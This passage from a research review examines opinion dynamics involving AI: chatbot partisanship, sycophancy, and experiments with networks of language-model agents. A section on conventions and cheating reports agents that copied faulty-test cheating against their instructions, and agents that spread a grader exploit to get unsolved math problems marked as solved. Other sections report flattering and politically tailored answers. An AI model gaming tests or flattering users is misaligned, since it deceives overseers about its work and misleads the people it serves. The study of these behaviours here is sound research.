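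Bos and Bosi conclude that a larger AI share calls for a stronger filter if errors would die out without AI, that is, if A(1 − δ) is below 1. But their own formula implies that such a society needs no filter. The total is a weighted average of A(1 − δ), for what people hear from one another, and (1 − δ)(1 − κ), for what they hear from AI. The AI factor is always below 1, so the average can exceed 1 only if A(1 − δ) does.

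In the worked case, A(1 − δ) is 1.14, so errors would grow even without AI. A larger AI share then makes this growth easier to stop, because AI output replaces conversation that exaggerates errors. At an AI share of 50 percent, the minimum filter falls to about 9 percent. Below a share of about 12 percent, even a perfect filter can't stop errors from growing.

AI can still destabilise a healthy society in this model if it discourages people from checking what they hear. Bos and Bosi analyse this effect separately. With an amplification of 1.04 and verification of 0.05, errors die out without AI. If people get 30 percent of their information from AI and verification drops to 0.02, the total rises to 1.007 and errors begin to grow.

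### Why segregation matters only for a while

Homophily does not appear in the formula for the minimum filter. It changes whom people listen to but not how much they listen in total, and the AI learns only from the average. Segregation therefore does not affect whether errors eventually grow or die out.

Segregation does affect how long an error stays concentrated in the group where it began. In the worked case, each round multiplies the difference in distortion between two equal groups by 0.798h. If a false belief starts in one group, the difference after three rounds is 0.4 percent of its initial size when 60 percent of contacts are inside the group, and 48 percent when 99 percent are. A regulator who must keep distortion below a fixed ceiling for the next few years may therefore need a stronger filter in a segregated society.

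Bos and Bosi prove only that the filter must be at least as strong, and their proof compares upper bounds on distortion rather than distortion itself. In two equal groups with the same pattern of contacts, average distortion follows the same path no matter how segregated the groups are. In that case, the extra filtering protects the group where the error started, but not society as a whole.

### Do both sides use the same system?

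Both models assume a single AI. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026), 1,884 Americans judged the output of four AI systems and then chose one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude. The partisan gap in choices was 10 percentage points in an early task and 20 points in a later one that paid participants for accurate answers. Overall, 71 percent of participants went back to a system they had preferred before.

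A similar pattern appears outside the laboratory. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that Renault and colleagues found Republicans overrepresented among people who asked Grok to check claims on X, and Democrats overrepresented among those who asked Perplexity, a rival chatbot. Grok's verdicts on 188 posts agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. So people who choose a system for political reasons don't necessarily get worse answers.

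The sorting is partial, but it undermines the assumption of equal reliance behind the more hopeful results. Complete sorting would also make AI slow agreement instead of speeding it up. If each group consulted an AI that exactly tracked its own members' opinions, each round would multiply the gap by (1 − β)h + β. With 99 percent of contacts inside the group and a reliance of 0.1, the gap would take 254 rounds to fall to 1 percent of its initial size, slightly longer than with no AI.

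Törnberg and colleagues tested whether separate audiences could push systems apart in this way. They trained pairs of identical language models on simulated feedback based on real survey answers. One copy in each pair got 90 percent of its feedback from simulated Democrats, and the other got 90 percent from simulated Republicans. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies gave different answers 41, 21 or 12 percent of the time, depending on the model. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the study had no comparison pairs trained on the same feedback. But in all five runs with each model, the copies differed on average in the expected political direction. With gentler training, the copies of two of the models differed on fewer than 4 percent of questions.

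Mixing the feedback mostly removed the effect. In a single run with a smaller model, the share of different answers fell from 32 percent with separate feedback to 17 percent when half the feedback came from the general population and 4 percent when all of it did. In Acemoglu and colleagues' terms, pooling feedback gives competing systems the same training weights.

Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users who choose among four systems, each of which learns from its own users. Small initial differences between the systems can attract different audiences, whose feedback makes the differences larger. Attention similarly follows the widest gap in opinion in Melguizo's model, but in this simulation the sources change as well as the listeners. The differences grow this way only if users care enough about political fit and the systems respond strongly enough to feedback. The choices in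 the human experiment are compatible with the differences growing or not, and its participants never chose between the systems that the partisan feedback had produced.

### Does one system give everyone the same answer?

Two groups can get different answers from the same chatbot. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested AI systems from six developers using scripted users who asked the same questions and differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed first. OpenAI's GPT consistently adapted its positions to the user. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Google's Gemma almost always refused to take a position. Claude refused most users but engaged more with conservatives, without adopting their views. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT also adjusted its answers when users had revealed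 their politics only through statements on other topics.

If the AI's answers to the two groups differ by d, the averaging model no longer predicts consensus. Personalised answers have the same effect as different news for each group, and the gap between the groups settles at βd/(1 − (1 − β)h). With a reliance of β = 0.1, the gap is 0.12d when 60 percent of contacts are inside the group (h = 0.2) and 0.85d when 99 percent are (h = 0.98).

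Users may also prefer an AI that flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that its advice was the most useful.

### Do opponents move closer?

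A shared AI can unite groups only if people change their minds when they use it. One conversation can have a large effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a preliminary study in which 1,000 people either talked with an AI that argued against their view of universal basic income or had an unrelated conversation. The arguments moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another. But in the main study, a field experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect on political views.

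The contrast is evidence against a fixed reliance that works the same way in every round. The contrast would make sense if people drift back to their first opinions after a conversation, as under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. But the persuasion in the field was also hidden, and may have been weaker than an open argument.

Other experiments use chatbots as stand-ins for political opponents or allies. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,069 Democrats and Republicans talked for five minutes either with a bot that played a typical member of the other party or with one that debated cats and dogs. Talking with the simulated opponent reduced hostility. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that partisan chatbots reduced polarization when they defied expectations, either by disagreeing with a user from their own party or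 by agreeing with a user from the other party.

These results support the models in which hostility and expectations about the other side keep people apart. They are weaker evidence for the models of a shared AI, because the chatbots worked by taking sides, while the AI in Acemoglu and colleagues' model brings groups together by giving both the same answer.

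## Experiments with networks of language-model agents

Language models increasingly exchange messages with one another as well as with people. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model writes messages or takes actions, guided by a prompt that may give it a role and a starting opinion. Companies run such agents in teams, and some social scientists use them as cheap substitutes for human participants. Researchers can choose the network that connects the agents, repeat a discussion hundreds of times and read every message. They measure an agent's opinion as a number it reports or as the position a second model infers from its text.

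### Agreement at the right speed on the wrong answer

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, ran 20 agents on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for 80 rounds, mostly on random networks. Each agent started out for, against or neutral on a topic such as Bitcoin or veganism, and its prompt stated how much weight to give its own opinion and its neighbours'. The agents usually came to agree, with a final standard deviation of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. As averaging predicts, disagreement halved about once every ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix. For an eigenvalue of 0.9, the predicted halving time is 6.6 rounds.

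But the agents agreed on a different value from the one averaging predicts. When Yazici and colleagues sorted opinions into for, neutral and against, the averaging formula correctly predicted the final category 32 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Groups that started in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups discussing veganism tended to end up in favour of it.

The likely reason is that the model has its own leaning on each topic. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* with 30 agents on random networks, some of them divided into communities. They used Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 on the topics of climate change, vaccines and gun control, and fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with one extra term, c × b.

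Here b is a single opinion shared by all agents. Its weight c, the anchoring weight m and the weight on averaging add up to 1. Including b cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88 percent. The fitted c was between 0.17 and 0.37, while m never exceeded 0.04.

With these weights, even complete segregation would preserve little of the disagreement between two groups. If neither group influences the other, the share of the original gap that remains is m/(m + c), which is at most 12 percent in all nine combinations of model and topic. The gap shrinks because both groups move towards b, as if they followed the same news outlet. Probine and colleagues caution that b may also reflect the prompts and how they measured opinions.

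*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) proposes a direct test in which groups of agents start at different average opinions. A group that starts ten points higher should end ten points higher if the agents are averaging, but the starting point shouldn't matter if they are returning to the model's own opinion. The table shows how far the final average was from the starting average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

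| | Nuclear power | Vaccines are harmful | The Earth is flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.7 | −28.3 | −46.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.4 | −26.6 | −46.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.7 | −6.5 | −18.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

All four models averaged on the debatable question, and Gemini averaged even on the shape of the Earth. This is hard to reconcile with the drift on Bitcoin and gun control in the other two experiments. One possible reason is that Yang's models are newer. Another is that agents that argue in text may have more opportunity to introduce the model's own views than agents that report a number.

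### What the same agents do alone

Agents in a group may converge on the same opinion even if they ignore one another, because each drifts toward it separately. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, therefore paired every group discussion with a run in which the same agents saw only their own earlier messages. They used 25 agents with assigned jobs and opinions and three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The runs lasted ten rounds and covered four topics, including abortion and immigration.

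The agents on their own lost 44 percent of the variance in their opinions, nearly all of it in the second round. In groups they lost 86 percent when every agent read all the others, 82 percent on a network of two blocks and 70 percent on a small-world network, which is a ring with a few long-range links. Groups ended up less diverse than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 runs. So conversation reduced diversity, but at least half of the loss would have happened without it.

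The groups didn't compromise either. In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still took a side took the same one. The average distance from neutral, on a scale where the maximum is 1, rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in groups and fell to 0.60 among agents on their own. This looks more like herding or biased assimilation than averaging. Opinions started evenly balanced around neutral, so averaging with everyone connected should have brought the agents close to neutral.

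### Do segregated links keep camps apart?

*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) is the most direct test of homophily. In it, 100 agents debated whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Half started out strongly agreeing and half strongly disagreeing. In each of 100 iterations, every agent debated a random neighbour and could then move one step towards or away from that neighbour's opinion. The homophily setting ranged from 0, where agents linked only to the opposite camp, through 0.5, where they had no preference, to 1, where they linked only to their own camp.

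With Llama 3.2 3B, agents moved towards agreeing with the statement at every setting up to 0.75, within about 20 iterations at 0.25 or below and more slowly at 0.5 and 0.75. At 1, several opinions still coexisted at the end. This fits the view that segregation delays consensus and only complete segregation prevents it.

With Gemma 3 4B, the two camps stayed at opposite ends at every level of homophily, even at 0, where agents met only opponents, so segregation can't be the cause of the split. When the researchers also told each agent how opinions were distributed among its neighbours, Gemma's agents began to shift towards agreement, but only at low and moderate homophily.

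The rules of the simulation account for part of the result. Two agents with the same opinion never change each other's minds, so two uniform camps with no links between them would last whichever language model was used. Cau and colleagues also tested only one topic and used only one network per setting.

Yang tested five leading models on a segregated network of two communities that started with different opinions. By default, the gap between the communities shrank to between 38 and 55 percent of its original size. When the prompt told agents to favour evidence for their own view, the gap stayed at 102 to 109 percent. Both versions used the same network, so the instruction caused the lasting disagreement.

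In the block network of Fadel and colleagues, about four fifths of the links connected agents in the same block, yet the two blocks' average opinions clearly differed at the end of only one of 36 runs. This is weak evidence against the idea that segregation preserves differences between groups, because the blocks started with nearly the same average opinion.

Other simulations have produced polarization. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) presents a framework for repeating such studies and attempts to reproduce one by Wang and colleagues. It reports that the original study found that showing agents mainly neighbours with similar beliefs can increase polarization. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) cites work by Piao and colleagues in which thousands of agents formed their own network and polarized. Choosing whom agents hear based on their current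 opinions may therefore matter more than a fixed segregated network, as it does in models where people stop listening to those whose opinions differ from their own.

### Which updating rule fits

Evidence for anchoring depends heavily on the prompt. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), small groups followed plain averaging almost perfectly when the prompt didn't mention their initial beliefs. When the prompt invited agents to consider those beliefs, the Friedkin–Johnsen rule described most models well. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) bases its whole theory on that rule. But Yang found that the Claude and GPT agents gave their first opinions a weight of at most 0.08 and stayed close to their latest opinions, which slows agreement without preventing it.

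Bounded confidence has less support. Probine and colleagues let agents give more weight to neighbours with similar opinions, and this improved the predictions by a few percent at most. But they cite earlier work by Ju and colleagues in which Hegselmann and Krause's bounded-confidence rule fitted single rounds well.

Some updates fit none of these rules. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) gave eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters a prior opinion and a peer's opinion, in 73,080 exchanges. Depending on the model, between 22 and 68 percent of the new opinions fell outside the range between these two opinions. Part of this is drift that also occurs without a peer, but 4 to 38 percent of updates left the range in the direction opposite to that drift. Neither averaging nor bounded confidence can produce such moves. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*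 (2026) reports that the opinions of some model families leave the range of everyone's initial opinions, so the Friedkin–Johnsen rule cannot describe those families either.

Dhayalkar then simulated 10,000 agents with the measured responses. With four of the eight models, populations came to believe widely held falsehoods, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory. The network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average opinion. The paper's title overstates what follows from this. The moves outside the range are evidence against averaging, but the connectivity result is not, because under averaging with mutual, equal weights, connectivity affects the speed of agreement but not the final average.

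An agent's response to one neighbour also doesn't predict its response to several. DeepSeek's agents moved 43 percent of the way towards a single neighbour's number, further than any other of Yang's five leading models, but hardly moved when a group argued in text. In discussions among six fully connected agents, the average spread of opinions after four rounds was 3 to 5 points with Claude and GPT, and 59 to 76 with DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen. Four rounds are too few to distinguish slow agreement from no agreement. Across 16 models, the measured response to a group predicted the final spread fairly well (a correlation of −0.70). *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that researchers can predict how far a post spreads through a network from one agent's responses, provided they measure those responses in the social context where the agent acts.

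### Conventions and cheating

In a coordination game, agents do well by choosing the same option as their partners, so there is no truth to discover. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that agents in such a game settle on a shared convention, and that the population can favour one option even if its agents show no preference when tested alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) adds that interaction can strengthen or override a model's existing preference, and that the outcome depends on group size. Testing one agent is therefore not enough to predict what a population will agree on.

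Rule-breaking can spread too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, so agents could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent worked for five rounds and saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others were planted to be always honest.

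Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of those with none. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but was 12 percent at the end when they posted warnings. Cheating reached 34 percent of agents on random networks and 26 percent on clustered ones, but there were too few networks to be sure of that difference.

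The 44 and 2 percent figures alone don't prove influence, because neighbours may share other reasons to cheat. For example, seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from 0 to 14 percent. Vaid's smaller experiments are stronger evidence, because they changed only what agents saw. When the record of teammates' work included one cheat marked as accepted, cheating rose from 44 to 96 percent with gpt-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 percent with gpt-4.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

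These results show that agents copy what they see nearby, but not that their opinions change. A neighbour's cheat supplies working code, which an agent can use without deciding that cheating is right. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again later in the same conversation (70 percent compared with 32 percent), so some of the effect can persist. None of the networks contained two camps with opposing views, so the study doesn't test whether segregation sustains disagreement.

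A practice can spread through a shared source without passing from neighbour to neighbour. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes a Google DeepMind report on 100 agents working on 71 mathematical problems. After the agents had correctly solved 37, one found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

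### Shared models, scripted roles and agreeable answers

Golub and Jackson's result that large crowds of averagers find the truth requires independent errors, but agents that run on the same model share many of their errors. If each agent's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation r, the average of n agents has error variance r + (1 − r)/n. With r at 0.5, 25 agents are about as accurate as two independent ones, and adding more hardly helps. Running agents alone and varying their starting points can show how much of a consensus comes from the shared model, but neither makes the agents' errors independent.

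Assigned roles can also determine the result. Fadel and colleagues told 13 of their 25 agents to give more weight to information that supported their beliefs, and Probine and colleagues reminded agents of their assigned stance at every post. When Yazici and colleagues left the agents' self-weights out of the prompts, the final disagreement rose from 0.083 to 0.165. Averaging partly described their agents' behavior because the prompts had told the agents to average.

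Agreeableness is a third problem. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), agents that started in opposed camps always came to agree with the statement they were discussing, and the pattern was much the same when the researchers reversed the statement. A group that agrees with both a statement and its opposite hasn't learned anything about the statement. Yang found that agents moved about as far towards an arbitrary number as towards a neighbour's opinion, so part of what looks like social influence may be a reaction to any number in the prompt.

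The design of an experiment can cue agents to produce the expected result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined a study in which agents read a summary of how many others had chosen each option. Leading models identified this as a conformity experiment. When agents instead took part in a real discussion, herding decreased and in some versions disappeared.

### Agents as stand-ins for people

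When a claim is about AI systems themselves, the agents' shared leanings and agreeableness are part of the finding. Developers sometimes use several agents to check one another's work, and that check is of little use if the agents fail in the same way. Fadel and colleagues tried three ways of prompting agents to keep their own views. These mostly delayed the loss of half the group's diversity by about one round, and none prevented it. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the strongest current models, because most of the experiments used small models, and the larger ones that Yang and Vaid tested differed greatly from one another.

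The same leanings cause errors when researchers use agents to draw conclusions about people. Some evidence supports using agents as stand-ins. According to *Agent-based Modeling*, Wang and colleagues found that their agents tracked observed polarization more closely than the Friedkin–Johnsen rule or bounded confidence did. But Probine and colleagues warn against replacing people with agents without separate validation, and the laboratory games with human players support the warning. Players often stuck to their own evidence when the majority contradicted it, whereas agents give almost no weight to their first opinions unless a prompt tells them to. Simulations with such agents would therefore tend to understate how long people disagree. And if researchers have to prompt agents to be stubborn to make a simulated split last, the simulation can't show that stubbornness keeps real groups apart.
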